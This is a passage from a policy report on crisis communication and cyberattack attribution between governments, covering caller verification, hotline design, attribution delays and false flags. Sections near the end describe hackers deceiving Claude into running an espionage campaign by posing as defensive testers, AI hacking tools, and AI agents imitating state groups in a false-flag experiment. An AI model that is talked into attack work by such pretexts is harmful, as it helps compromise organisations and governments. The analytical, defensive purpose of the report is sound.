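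In a call-back, the official who receives a call hangs up and dials a number already on file. This defeats a false caller ID or a cloned voice, unless the attacker also controls the telephone exchange. It doesn't work if the official dials a number the caller just supplied. Pakistan's procedure did use the caller's number, so its real protection came from checking with the foreign ministry and the diplomatic mission. A call-back adds a few minutes, which is little when five hours are available, but officials in a hurry may still skip it.

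Two governments can also agree on code phrases, such as the answer to a question that only the real counterpart would know. An attacker who clones an official's voice would still need to know the answer. An eavesdropper could learn a phrase the first time someone uses it, so each one should be used only once. An attacker might also use a cloned voice to trick an aide into revealing a phrase before it is used.

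Biometric checks measure a person's body, and AI affects some of them much more than others. A leader's speeches give an imitator hours of the voice and video that voiceprints and facial recognition examine. Steins rates voiceprints as medium for security with a high risk of misuse, and iris scans as high for security with a low risk. A scanner built into the device can check an iris or fingerprint directly, so a fake video sent from elsewhere would not pass. But governments may find it intrusive to prove a leader's identity to a rival this way. Biometrics are probably most useful for stopping a thief from using a genuine device, with keys and call-backs to deal with remote impostors.

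### When the attack also hits the channel

An attack on a power grid or telephone network may disable the link officials need to discuss it. Walker and Wehsener describe two accidental failures that show the danger. In 1961 a broken connection cut off the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers from three missile-warning systems, and staff there wondered whether an attack had begun. On 11 September 2001 President Vladimir Putin, worried by the raised alert of American nuclear forces, tried to reach President George W. Bush for reassurance. The White House could not connect the two men because it had trouble reaching Bush's aircraft.

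A compromised network can be more of a problem than one that has failed, because it still seems to work. An intruder in the foreign ministry's email could read a draft question to the neighbouring government, see how much the victim knows, and delay or delete the message. Encryption between the two devices would hide the text and expose any changes, but it can't guarantee delivery or protect words typed on an infected computer. Walker and Wehsener observe that many states consider an intercepted message worse than one that never arrives. A government that suspects an intruder may therefore decide not to send a message.

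Some of these losses would be deliberate, since armed forces plan to attack an enemy's communications early in a war. Paul Bracken of Yale, in an essay for the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that attacking a nuclear power's communications raises the risk of uncontrolled escalation. An AI agent spreading through commercial networks could cut off both governments at once, even if each wanted to keep talking.

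### The Institute's remedies

Steins sets out four ways in which crisis communication fails and proposes remedies for each.

| Failure | Steins's example | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides lack shared rules for using the line | The US-Russian military line in Syria | Voluntary rules on answering and on wording messages | Slow to agree among states that distrust each other |
| One side uses the line to threaten or delay | China's conditions for talking | The same rules, with regular exchanges and notices of events such as missile tests | Notices may expose military activity |
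| AI imitates a leader | A fake video of Kyiv's mayor | Biometric checks on each device | Privacy worries and incompatible national systems |
| An electromagnetic pulse or a cyberattack disables the link | Sabotage of infrastructure during a crisis | A hardened network with many routes | High cost, and rivals may see it as a hostile step |

In the Syrian case, the equipment worked. Russia used the line to tell American forces to leave a position before an attack, and the Americans replied that they were staying. The Russians misread their intent, attacked, and suffered dozens of casualties. Rules on wording might have made the American reply harder to misread. It is less clear that voluntary rules would change the behaviour of a government that benefits from not answering.

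The hardened network is part of CATALINK, a proposed back-up link for leaders of nuclear-armed states. *Last Chance* (Nautilus Institute, Stanley Center and Technology for Global Security, 2020) describes its design. Each government would have a small, very simple computer called a Puck to encrypt short text messages and possibly images and voice. Anyone could inspect the Puck's design, down to the processor, and each government could have its chips made at a factory it trusts. Users would exchange cryptographic keys in person beforehand and unlock the device with a password and a physical security key.

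The Puck would connect to a relay network called ROCCS, which could use the internet, satellites, fibre-optic cables or radio. If these failed, surviving relays could form a mesh, in which each device passes messages to its neighbours, routing them around broken devices. A mesh network was the only network available in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. ROCCS would run all the time, partly because emergency equipment that sits idle often fails when people need it. Constant encrypted traffic also hides the moment leaders start talking.

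The designers estimate that sending and reading a message would take about ten minutes at best, including a first translation. Governments could shorten this by storing translated messages in advance. Ten minutes is about a third of a 29-minute breakout, but much less than the hours that officials spend on clearance and inquiry.

Five years after the design appeared, CATALINK was still a concept. Steins (2025), in *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications*, reports that experts at a workshop wanted the Institute to bring in Russian and Chinese engineers, whose governments would otherwise have little reason to trust the equipment.

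CATALINK would protect best against outages and impostors. In 2008 a message without the right key would have failed at once, if Zardari's staff had refused to accept threats by ordinary telephone. In 1995 a read receipt would have shown Norway that someone in Moscow had opened the notice, but not that the radar crews had seen it. Wei could have left a Puck unanswered as easily as a telephone, and North Korea could switch one off. Broken equipment caused none of these four failures, so a more reliable link would solve only part of the problem.

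### One message by several routes

Back-up channels also help officials catch a fake. Mukherjee said in a statement carried by Outlook India that "friends from third countries" had told India about the 2008 hoax call. Pakistan and India did not discover the hoax by talking to each other. Rice could check the story because she had her own line to Mukherjee.

Extra channels can also produce contradictions among genuine officials. On 1 December 2008 a senior Indian diplomat told the US embassy that Mukherjee had telephoned Zardari. The same day India's national security adviser told the ambassador that he had not. The diplomat corrected her account on 3 December, according to US cables described in The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*. The ambassador suspected that she had made an innocent mistake, inferring a call from notes Mukherjee's office had prepared in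 case Zardari rang. The air force alert was over by the time she corrected it, and a leader with three hours to decide might have acted on the wrong version.

A leaders' hotline can make conflicting messages more likely. Walker and Wehsener quote the scholar Steven Miller, who points out that such a line bypasses most of the government, so a minister who hasn't heard about the call may tell the rival something different. Agreement between two channels doesn't prove much either if the same impostor is behind both. Sheikh, for example, called both Pakistan's president and its army chief.

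The risk of contradiction comes from having several people speak for a government rather than from having several communication routes. A government can keep its back-up routes and reduce confusion by naming one office to write its messages, numbering each one and sending the same text by every route. If a rival receives one version of message 14 by satellite and a different one by radio, it knows to call back before doing anything else.

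## What to say before the attacker is known

When officials first contact a rival over a crisis channel, they usually won't know who the attacker is. They can send what the evidence already supports and say plainly what they don't know. An immediate accusation may be wrong, and waiting for certainty could delay the message for months.

### The machine, the operator and the sponsor

After the power failure in the earlier example, the victim's government wants to know which machine sent the commands, who was controlling it, and whether a state ordered, paid for or tolerated the attack. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) divide attribution along similar lines. Their tactical layer covers how the attackers did it, the operational layer covers the attack as a whole and what sort of attacker would mount it, and the strategic layer covers who is responsible and why. They argue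 that uncertainty tends to grow as investigators move from technical questions to political ones.

The work also tends to get slower. Engineers can often find the sending machine's address in their own logs within hours. But attackers usually work through machines they have rented or broken into, so the address may belong to an innocent company. To find the operator, investigators need records from hosting firms and payment companies, often in several countries, and a court or foreign police force may have to approve each request. To find the sponsor, they need evidence of a relationship, such as an order or a salary, which is unlikely to be in the victim's logs. An intelligence agency may have an intercepted call that proves the relationship but not want to reveal that it was listening. *The attribution problem and cyber armed attacks* adds that a state seeking to respond in self-defence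 faces legal as well as technical hurdles.

Investigators don't always work in this order. Rid and Buchanan point out that intelligence or the political situation sometimes alerts senior officials before engineers notice anything. An agency that already reads the hackers' email might know the sponsor before anyone finds the machine. The amount of damage often determines how many investigators a government assigns. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree, so a government can match the strength of its message to its evidence.

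### How long governments take to name an attacker

The table shows how long attribution took in five well-known cases. Hackers stole and destroyed data from Sony Pictures, a film studio. WannaCry and NotPetya were malicious programs that spread around the world. In the SolarWinds case, spies hid code in updates from an American software company. The attack on Viasat disabled satellite modems as Russia invaded Ukraine.

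| Incident | Counted from | Official statement | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014: the FBI blames North Korea | 25 |
| Viasat | 24 February 2022 | 10 May 2022: the EU, Britain and the United States blame Russia | 75 |
| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 (public disclosure) | 15 April 2021: the United States names Russia's foreign intelligence service | 123 |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 19 December 2017: the White House blames North Korea | 221 |
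| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018: Britain and the United States blame the Russian military | 233 |

These figures depend on where the count starts and which statement ends it. The latency for SolarWinds would be more than a year if counted from March 2020, when the hackers began sending out their altered updates. But only 23 days after the disclosure, American agencies said the hackers were likely Russian in origin.

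Governments also often reach a private judgement well before they announce it. The Washington Post reported in January 2018 that the CIA had attributed NotPetya to Russian military hackers with high confidence in November 2017. Some of the delay is therefore political, as governments consult allies and decide how much evidence to release. Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* calls attribution tedious but says states have got better at it.

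The quickest statement in the table, on the Sony attack, drew doubts that a slower one might have avoided. Edwards (2017) writes that experts were sceptical about North Korea's role until the FBI supplied more evidence.

Even 25 days is ten times the 60 hours that two unprepared governments need to exchange a question and an answer. If a government uses its crisis channel only to make accusations, the channel will probably go unused while leaders choose their response.

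### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified American military computers while the United States was moving troops, aircraft and warships to the Persian Gulf during a dispute with Iraq over UN weapons inspections. Investigators called the series of break-ins Solar Sunrise. The FBI told its field offices in a memo of 18 February, *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called them "the most organized and systematic" attack the Pentagon had seen, according to the National Security Archive (2023).

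*Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) recounts how officials had to work out quickly whether they faced ordinary hackers or an Iraqi attack. Some of the activity was in the United Arab Emirates, on the same gulf as Iraq, which seemed to fit an Iraqi attack. But there was also activity in Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan, according to The IT Law Wiki. The intruders had compromised more than 500 computer systems with only moderately sophisticated tools. They turned out to be two high-school students in California and their mentor, an 18-year-old Israeli.

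The officials had factual grounds to suspect Iraq, since the intrusions were widespread and persistent and coincided with a military build-up. But none of this identified who was responsible. If Washington had accused Iraq in mid-February, it would have given leaders who were already considering air strikes a false reason to launch them. *Honing Cyber Attribution* warns that wrong accusations can also produce self-reinforcing animosity between governments.

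The United States could reasonably have asked the Emirates who was using a particular machine, whether the user was an Iraqi officer or a Californian teenager. Asking Baghdad would have been less useful, because Iraq could truthfully have denied involvement and few people in Washington would have believed it.

The case is stronger evidence against early accusations than for the value of early questions, because American investigators found the teenagers through technical tracing and police work. But it does show that a government can badly misjudge an attacker's importance from the timing of an attack. The Pentagon had reason to expect this difficulty, since a no-notice exercise in 1997 had tested how the government would handle an attack on its networks. A Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing that covers Solar Sunrise also describes attributing attacks as "very difficult" and national decision-making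 as too slow for them.

### A menu of first messages

The table lists six possible first messages, from least to most accusatory. A sender can combine them and move down the table as the evidence improves.

| Message | Evidence it needs | What it reveals | What it commits the sender to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of facts | Logs or physical damage that confirm the event | That the victim has noticed, and how badly the attack hurt it | Correcting the report if the facts change |
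| Request for information | A trace that leads to the recipient's territory | Which trace the victim has found | Giving the recipient time to look |
| Request to stop traffic | Precise addresses, and signs that the traffic is harmful and continuing | The indicators, and perhaps that the victim can't block the attack alone | Telling the recipient when the traffic stops or if an address was wrong |
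| Reserved position | None about the attacker | That the victim is still considering a response | Very little, beyond continuing to investigate |
| Conditional warning | Good reason to think the recipient can control what happens next | What the victim fears most and where its limit lies | Acting if the recipient ignores the warning |
| Accusation | Evidence about the operator and the sponsor that can survive a challenge | Possibly intelligence sources and methods | Defending the charge, and probably responding to the attack |

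A government that reserves its position tells the recipient that it has not decided who is responsible and is keeping its options open. This lets it ask for help without seeming to accept the recipient's innocence. It may also discourage the recipient from assuming that the matter is over.

A conditional warning is riskier, because it can commit a government to act before it knows who attacked it. Suppose the victim tells its neighbour that it will disable the rented servers if they are used in another attack. If a criminal gang controls the servers, the neighbour may be unable to prevent a second attack. A third party that wants the two governments to fight could also attack again to trigger the threat. The victim would then have to carry out its threat against the wrong target or reveal that it was bluffing. The victim can reduce this risk by using the warning to ask only for steps the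 neighbour can take, such as disconnecting the servers by a certain time.

Rid and Buchanan note that a public accusation may lead attackers to abandon an operation or change tactics. It can also help a government win support from its allies. But small errors are damaging, as the US Justice Department found when, on 26 August 2026, it seized internet domains that it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against American targets. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that the American statement lacked evidence, according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also complained that Washington had never responded to China's accusation that the US National Security Agency had attacked China's time-keeping centre.

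The Justice Department then had to correct its announcement. The hackers' tools had targeted the Senate and the Federal Reserve but not breached them, according to YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026). The department could have corrected a private first message with much less embarrassment.

Asking questions early is also risky, because a guilty government that learns which server the victim has found can wipe it, warn the hackers or move the operation elsewhere. The victim can copy its own evidence before sending the message, but it can't copy a foreign server it doesn't control. When people are losing electricity or medical care, stopping the traffic will usually matter more than continuing to watch the hackers. In a quiet espionage case, the victim may prefer to keep watching.

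### What the UN norms ask of both governments

In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace. Under one norm, states should consider all relevant information about an incident, including its wider context, its consequences and the difficulty of attribution. Under another, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out with information and communications technologies.

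The word "knowingly" in the norm gives a first message some diplomatic force. A neighbour can reasonably say that it didn't know about the rented servers, but that excuse is much weaker once it has received their addresses and the times of the attack. The victim can therefore cite the norm when it asks the neighbour to stop the traffic, without claiming that the neighbour launched the attack.

A second group of experts added detail to the procedure in 2021. They said the affected state should notify the state that the activity is coming from, and that state should acknowledge the notice and make reasonable efforts to help. Acknowledging the notice does not mean agreeing with it. The experts also said that a state is not responsible for an incident solely because it originated in its territory. A duty officer can therefore confirm receipt quickly, without first asking lawyers whether a reply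 would admit responsibility.

These norms aren't binding, and a government can acknowledge a message and then do nothing. They are useful mainly because they give rivals wording that both have already accepted.

### A sample message

If the power failed at 07:00 and both governments kept to the well-prepared timetable, the victim's first message might read:

> **Message 1, sent at 09:15 UTC.** Please confirm receipt. At 07:00 UTC today, the power failed across our eastern region. The commands that opened the breakers came from three servers in your territory (high confidence). Someone sent them deliberately (moderate confidence). We do not know who controlled the servers, and we have reached no judgement on whether any government was involved. Our technical team is sending yours the server addresses and the times of the commands. Please block traffic from these servers to our power companies,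 preserve the servers' records, and tell us who rented them. Please reply by 12:00 UTC, even if your inquiry is unfinished. We reserve our position on responsibility and will correct this message if we learn that any of it is wrong.

The sample combines the first four messages on the menu. It asks the neighbour to block traffic to the power companies instead of shutting the servers down, because a shutdown could also harm the servers' other users. The deadline follows the same timetable.

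Each confidence level applies to a single claim, so the neighbour can see that the victim is surer about the machines than about the motive. The two governments need to agree beforehand on what the words mean. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for a probability of 55% to 80%, and "confidence" for the quality of the evidence behind a judgement. A translator who confuses the two could turn a tentative judgement into a firm one.

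### How AI changes the evidence

Investigators often recognise hackers by their habits, such as the code they reuse, the order in which they search a network and the mistakes they repeat. An AI tool can give many operators the same habits. A recent example is Artex, a hacking tool whose AI agents carry out steps that used to need a person. Constantin (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that a Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 to help defenders, and that hackers adapted it for attacks. The developer withdrew the public code in October, but copies and modified versions still circulate.

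YAC News reports that Microsoft has seen six groups use Artex. Two are criminal gangs, two work for China, and two work for North Korea. Researchers had also found more than 1,600 of its control consoles exposed on the internet by early November. An investigator who finds traces of Artex therefore learns something about how the attack worked but very little about who was behind it.

The same thing happened after an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a tool, built from two open-source agent frameworks, that ran up to eight AI agents over four days. It mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) reports that later that month another security company documented a Chinese-speaking individual using the same underlying framework for a separate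 operation.

The AI model behind a tool can also be a source of evidence, depending on where it runs. The provider of a hosted model runs it on its own computers and can see the operator's instructions, and often an account, a payment method and requests aimed at other victims. Governments would not normally have this information. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and an attacker who runs one on private machines leaves no provider log.

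Dream, the Israeli company that investigated the Taiwan attack, could not determine which model the attackers had used. Lee argues that the growing use of Chinese models makes attacks harder to trace, partly because their makers don't report criminal misuse. But when hackers use a Chinese company's hosted service, that company may still have records. A victim could ask Beijing to have the company preserve them, as it would for a server's records.

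Microsoft said in *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) that people still controlled the objectives, the targeting and the decision to deploy when attackers used AI, although it had seen early experiments with more independent agents. The choice of victims can therefore still suggest what the people behind an operation want, but it will be a weaker clue if they begin to let agents choose the targets.

### GTG-1002

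The best-known example of a provider's view comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its programming tool, Claude Code, and spent about ten days mapping the operation. On 13 November 2025, it published a report attributing the hacking with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

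The hackers went after roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies and government agencies, according to Echelon Cyber's *Cyber Intelligence Weekly*. They broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. The hackers had persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company.

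Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the authorities and industry partners, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. Anthropic also found evidence that the hackers had let others use the operation, so even a provider that can see an account may not know everyone using it.

China's embassy in Washington denied involvement. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no indicators to check, and Beijing could have made the same objection. By 14 November, the security company ZeroFox (2025) was telling its customers about a Chinese state-sponsored campaign that used an AI coding tool.

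The company publicly named the hackers' sponsor about two months after noticing them, faster than every government in the table except in the Sony case. Its logs gave it a head start, but a provider usually needs other evidence to connect an account in its logs to a state. Companies have shared such evidence before. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how Microsoft gave OpenAI data on known attackers' infrastructure so that OpenAI could look for misuse of its own platform.

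AI companies are not part of the crisis channels between governments. If Washington had wanted to ask Beijing about GTG-1002, it would have depended on Anthropic for much of its evidence. The company might have been reluctant to let a rival government see how it detects misuse. Washington could have sent only the conclusion, but Beijing would then have had to trust an American company's finding without seeing the evidence.

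### The breaches that officials linked to China in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China had probably used Artex to break into several American government systems. The breaches had come to light in November. They affected an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center (a police database), and systems at the Agriculture Department. The department had confirmed on 20 November that a cyber threat had forced its farm payment applications offline, according to YAC News.

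The officials who spoke to the Times were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had broken into the intelligence system, but described the hackers' role in the FBI breach only as likely, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). They had become "more confident" about China since the first reports in November, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026).

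Some headlines dropped these distinctions. A Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), called the hackers "suspected" in its first sentence but not in its headline. Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026) quoted the Times's words "most likely responsible" but left the doubt out of its headline.

The officials cited the use of Artex, other forensic details and the choice of targets, according to YAC News. SpyCloud, a security company in Texas, found that activity on a server the hackers seemed to be renting matched the working day in China. Artex is weak evidence by itself, and several other countries share China's time zone. The case for China probably depends most on the targets and on forensic details that the officials didn't publish. The officials didn't say whether the hackers worked for China's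 security ministry, its army or a private contractor.

IANS reports that no American agency had publicly blamed China by the evening of 4 December. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had warned about Artex on 30 November without naming any victims or country. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, told the Times that Beijing opposed using cybersecurity "to smear China", and called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity. Beijing was responding to an accusation from anonymous officials, with little published evidence to examine or dispute.

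Neither Reuters nor IANS mentions any use of a crisis channel, including the US-China channel for AI incidents. Washington may have used one privately, since governments often keep such messages secret. Or it may have seen no need, since governments rarely expect a rival to apologise for spying. President Trump had said "We spy on China; they spy on us" shortly before his November summit with Xi Jinping.

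Officials still didn't know how serious the breaches were, or whether the hackers were doing more than opportunistic probing. In November, Washington could have told Beijing which systems were affected and asked about any server it had traced, without taking a position on who was responsible. This would not have required the greater confidence officials had by December, though it might have shown the hackers which of their servers investigators were watching.

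## Allowing for false flags

Some of the published evidence against China in December 2026, such as the use of Artex and the hackers' working hours, would be easy to fake. Nobody has shown that someone framed China, but Washington has to allow for the possibility before it accuses Beijing.

A false flag is an operation built to look like someone else's work. If it succeeds, the victim contacts the wrong government. The accused government then needs a way to answer, and the victim has to take the answer seriously even though the evidence seems to contradict it.

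### Three attacks that looked like someone else's

On the evening of 8 April 2015, hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and put Islamic State propaganda on its website and social media accounts. The disguise was easy to believe because jihadist gunmen had killed 17 people in and around Paris three months earlier. Interior minister Bernard Cazeneuve said the attack was probably linked to terrorism, DW reported.

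France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, was more careful. In *Attaque informatique contre TV5 Monde* (2015), a statement issued the next evening, it said it could not yet be certain about the attackers' methods or origin. NPR reported that Wassim Nasr, an expert on jihadists at the news channel France 24, had noticed that the hackers' Arabic was full of mistakes and concluded that they were not Arabs.

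ANSSI's technicians had tried to restore service without erasing the traces of the intrusion, and those traces eventually exposed the false flag. Packet Storm reported that the security company Trend Micro had matched them to malware used by APT28, a Russian hacking group, but could not say who was behind a later data leak. On 9 June a judicial source told AFP that investigators were now focusing on Russian hackers. Britain blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in October 2018. France formally did so only in April 2025, in the Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025). According to *Compromise of TV5 Monde*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, it is still unknown why Russia would pose as Islamic State in France.

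In February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a program called Olympic Destroyer wiped data from thousands of computers. Its makers had given it a forged record of the tools used to build it, copied from malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. The forgery wrongly implicated North Korea.

Analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky noticed the match four days after the attack and thought it "too good to be true", according to the company's research site, Securelist. According to another Kaspersky account, however, the match first led researchers to conclude tentatively that Lazarus was responsible. They changed their minds after working at one of the affected sites in South Korea. The forged record listed much older tools than the hackers had actually used to build the program. The analysts also found another copy of the program,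 which the hackers had apparently finished in a hurry and forgotten to disguise. Kaspersky announced its findings on 8 March, The Japan Times (2018) reported.

By then, unnamed American officials had told the Washington Post that the GRU was responsible, according to SiliconANGLE's *US intelligence officials point finger at Russia over Olympic hacking* (2018). Britain and the United States formally accused the GRU in October 2020. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) described the GRU as "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible.

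Talos, Cisco's research arm, compared Olympic Destroyer with malware from several groups. It found resemblances to North Korean and Chinese tools and to NotPetya, but no clear sign of who was responsible. London and Washington later blamed the same GRU unit for both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. The real culprit was therefore among the suspects within weeks, but analysts who had only the malware could not tell a genuine resemblance from a planted one.

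Turla is a hacking group that Computer Weekly says has suspected links to Russia's Federal Security Service. It broke into the systems of Iranian hackers, took their tools and used some of their access to spy on victims, mostly in the Middle East. According to NCSC's *UK and US intelligence exposes Turla group attack*, a British announcement of October 2019, the attacks would have looked Iranian to victims in more than 35 countries. Turla did not need to forge anything to create that impression. In a joint advisory the same day, the NSA (2019) said the Iranian hackers almost certainly did not know what Turla was doing.

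A victim may blame the wrong state even when the attacker did not mean to frame it. In January 2018, a server that an Iranian group controlled delivered a password-stealing tool that, as far as investigators knew, only Turla used. This exposed Turla's involvement. Symantec's *Waterbug* (2019) describes the incident and doubts that Turla meant to frame Iran, because Turla attacked other machines on the same network from its own servers. It may only have wanted access to the network. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024) reports that Turla used the tools and infrastructure of at least six other groups over seven years, and only for espionage.

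In late 2017 and early 2018, the British agency published warnings about two of the tools as part of Turla's activity. It had identified the intruder correctly but was mistaken about the origin of the tools, which it later found were very likely Iranian.

### How much a planted clue should count

Suppose the victim's analysts think there is a 60% chance that the neighbour, State A, caused the power failure in the earlier example. They then find a piece of code that State A's hackers often use. They would expect to find it in 70% of attacks by State A and in 10% of attacks by anyone else.

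In 100 such incidents, State A would be guilty of 60 and would leave the code in 42 of them. Others would be guilty of 40 and would leave it in four. The analysts would therefore find the code 46 times, and State A would be guilty in 42 of those cases:

P(A is guilty, given the code) = (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.42 / 0.46 ≈ 91%

Now suppose that others sometimes plant the code to frame State A, so that it appears in 50% of their attacks, or 20 cases instead of four. State A would then be guilty in 42 of the 62 cases where the code appears, or about 68%. The chance that the victim is accusing an innocent government would rise from one in 11 to nearly one in three, even though the code is the same.

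The table repeats the calculation for other rates of framing.

| Chance of finding the code if State A is innocent | Chance that State A is guilty once analysts find it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 50% | 68% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 54% |

At 70%, the code is worthless as evidence because it is equally likely to appear whether or not State A is guilty. Above 70%, finding the code is slight evidence that State A is innocent. The Kaspersky analysts reasoned similarly when they distrusted a perfect match.

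More clues of the same kind may not help much. If analysts found two such pieces of code and treated them as independent, they would be 99% sure of State A's guilt under the original figures. But a forger who can copy one piece can probably copy both. Evidence that is hard to plant is worth more. An intercepted order that was ten times as likely to exist if State A was guilty would raise the probability of guilt from 68% to about 95%.

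These percentages are assumptions, and the framing rate is the hardest to estimate because nobody knows how many false flags have succeeded. Analysts can still try several values and see whether their conclusion changes.

For the person drafting the message, the main danger is that confidence about the code turns into confidence about the culprit. On the American intelligence scale, 91% is "very likely" and 68% is only "likely". A follow-up to the earlier sample message could keep the two claims apart:

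> **Message 2.** The program that opened the breakers contains code that your armed forces have used before (high confidence). Someone else may have copied it. We have not reached a judgement on your government's role. If others have had access to this code, please tell us who and when, and send us anything we can check.

An innocent government can answer this message without first rebutting an accusation. If the victim instead wrote "your armed forces attacked our grid (high confidence)", it would be wrong in almost a third of such cases. A drawback of the careful version is that a guilty neighbour learns which code to stop using.

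### When a third party wants a fight

Cold War strategists worried about "catalytic war", in which a third country tricks two nuclear powers into fighting each other. The militant who posed as India's foreign minister in 2008 tried something similar by telephone. A hacker can do it by attacking one rival and planting evidence that points to the other.

Schneier (2018), in *Russians Hacked the Olympics*, suspected a motive of this kind in Pyeongchang. He thought the hackers who tried to blame North Korea probably wanted to disrupt something between the two Koreas and the United States, though he admitted he did not know. The timing fits, since the Koreas had reopened their border hotline that January and their athletes marched together at the opening ceremony. But the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) gives a simpler motive, retaliation for the doping penalties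 that kept Russian athletes from competing under their own flag. In that case, the hackers may have posed as North Koreans only to avoid blame.

An innocent government that suspects a third party has a good reason to share evidence, because it may otherwise suffer sanctions or a counterattack for something it didn't do, while the real attacker gets the quarrel it wanted. In the power-failure example, the neighbour could hand over the rental records for the servers or show that someone had stolen its code. The victim has a reason to examine this evidence, because retaliating against the wrong state would make it a second enemy and leave the real attacker unharmed.

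The Turla case shows why an innocent government might stay silent. To clear itself, Tehran would have had to admit that the tools belonged to its hackers, that those hackers had broken into some of the same networks first, and that they had lost control of their own servers, so it might have preferred to remain a suspect. Tehran also had nothing to share while its hackers were unaware of the intruders. An innocent government may first learn that someone is using its tools when another government asks about them over a crisis channel.

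A guilty government will also say that someone framed it, because this is easy to say and sometimes true. If 95% of innocent governments and 90% of guilty ones would make this plea, hearing it should lower the victim's estimate of guilt only from 68% to about 67%. Talos warned in 2018 that public mistakes by investigators make such denials easier, since a guilty state can cite the wrong accusations as proof that nobody knows who was responsible. But ignoring every such plea makes framing more effective, so the victim can instead ask for details, such as when the thieves stole the code and which machines they used.

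### Whether AI makes imitation easier

The most direct test so far is in *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026). They instructed AI agents to imitate one of five well-known state groups (three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean), using public descriptions of each group's habits. The agents attacked two simulated networks defended by other AI agents, in 20 runs in total.

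On a company network, the AI agents broke in every time, and between 55% and 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the published profile of the group they were imitating. A military network with better internal divisions kept most of the agents near the edge, where they behaved in much the same way whichever group they were imitating. In every run, the agents began with the same kinds of scanning and password-guessing. Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with access to a suitable model could now run a false-flag operation.

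That goes further than the experiment does. State groups share many techniques, so part of each match could also fit another group. Comparing lists of techniques also doesn't show whether the agents would fool an experienced investigator. The agents wrote no custom malware and didn't try to remove their traces. Distinctive malware helped expose both the TV5Monde hackers and Turla, so an imitation without it may be less convincing. More capable models could narrow these gaps, since all the attackers ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which is less capable than the two models that later took over the AI Security Institute's hardened network.

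Hackers' use of the same agents may complicate attribution sooner than agents' ability to imitate other hackers. If State A's hackers switch to widely available agents, their usual code might appear in only 40% of their attacks and 30% of everyone else's. Finding that code would then raise the victim's estimate of the probability that State A was responsible from 60% to only 67%, about the same as in the framing example, even if nobody was trying to frame State A.

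AI could also help expose false flags by comparing a new program with far more old ones than a person could read, but the tools have weaknesses. *LCC-LLM* (2026) presents a system that ties each judgement about malware to evidence in its code, partly because existing AI analysis can include invented claims about threats. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) includes a test of whether a model can recognise a deliberately misleading signature. Balassone and colleagues also cite earlier work that found language models inconsistent and overconfident when they name attackers. Overconfidence would be a particular problem in the first hours of a crisis, when officials badly want to know who is responsible.

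For now, AI seems to have made it easy to roughly imitate another attacker's methods, but a forgery that survives expert examination still takes skill. A rough imitation may be enough to mislead a victim who plans to act the same day.

### The sceptics and the clock

Sceptics say false flags are rare and usually fail. Microsoft calls Turla's use of other hackers' access "somewhat unusual". American prosecutors described the 2018 attempt to pose as North Korean hackers as a failed false flag, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks*. Paul Chichester, a director at the British agency that exposed Turla, said the agency's capabilities would ultimately let it identify hackers who try to mask their identity. None of the three cases led a government to retaliate against the wrong state.

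If framing is rare, it should not change the estimate much. Suppose one in 20 of the other attackers plants State A's code and the rest leave it 10% of the time, as before. The chance that State A is guilty falls only from 91% to 88%.

But a low average may mislead, because third parties can choose when to act. They have most to gain from framing a state when it is already close to war with the victim, which is also when the victim is most ready to believe the worst of it. The record of failed false flags is also incomplete evidence, because one that fooled everyone would be recorded as an ordinary attack by the state it framed.

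The time that each exposure took is a more practical problem for the sceptics.

| Case | First known doubt about the disguise | First public report of the real attacker | First formal government attribution |
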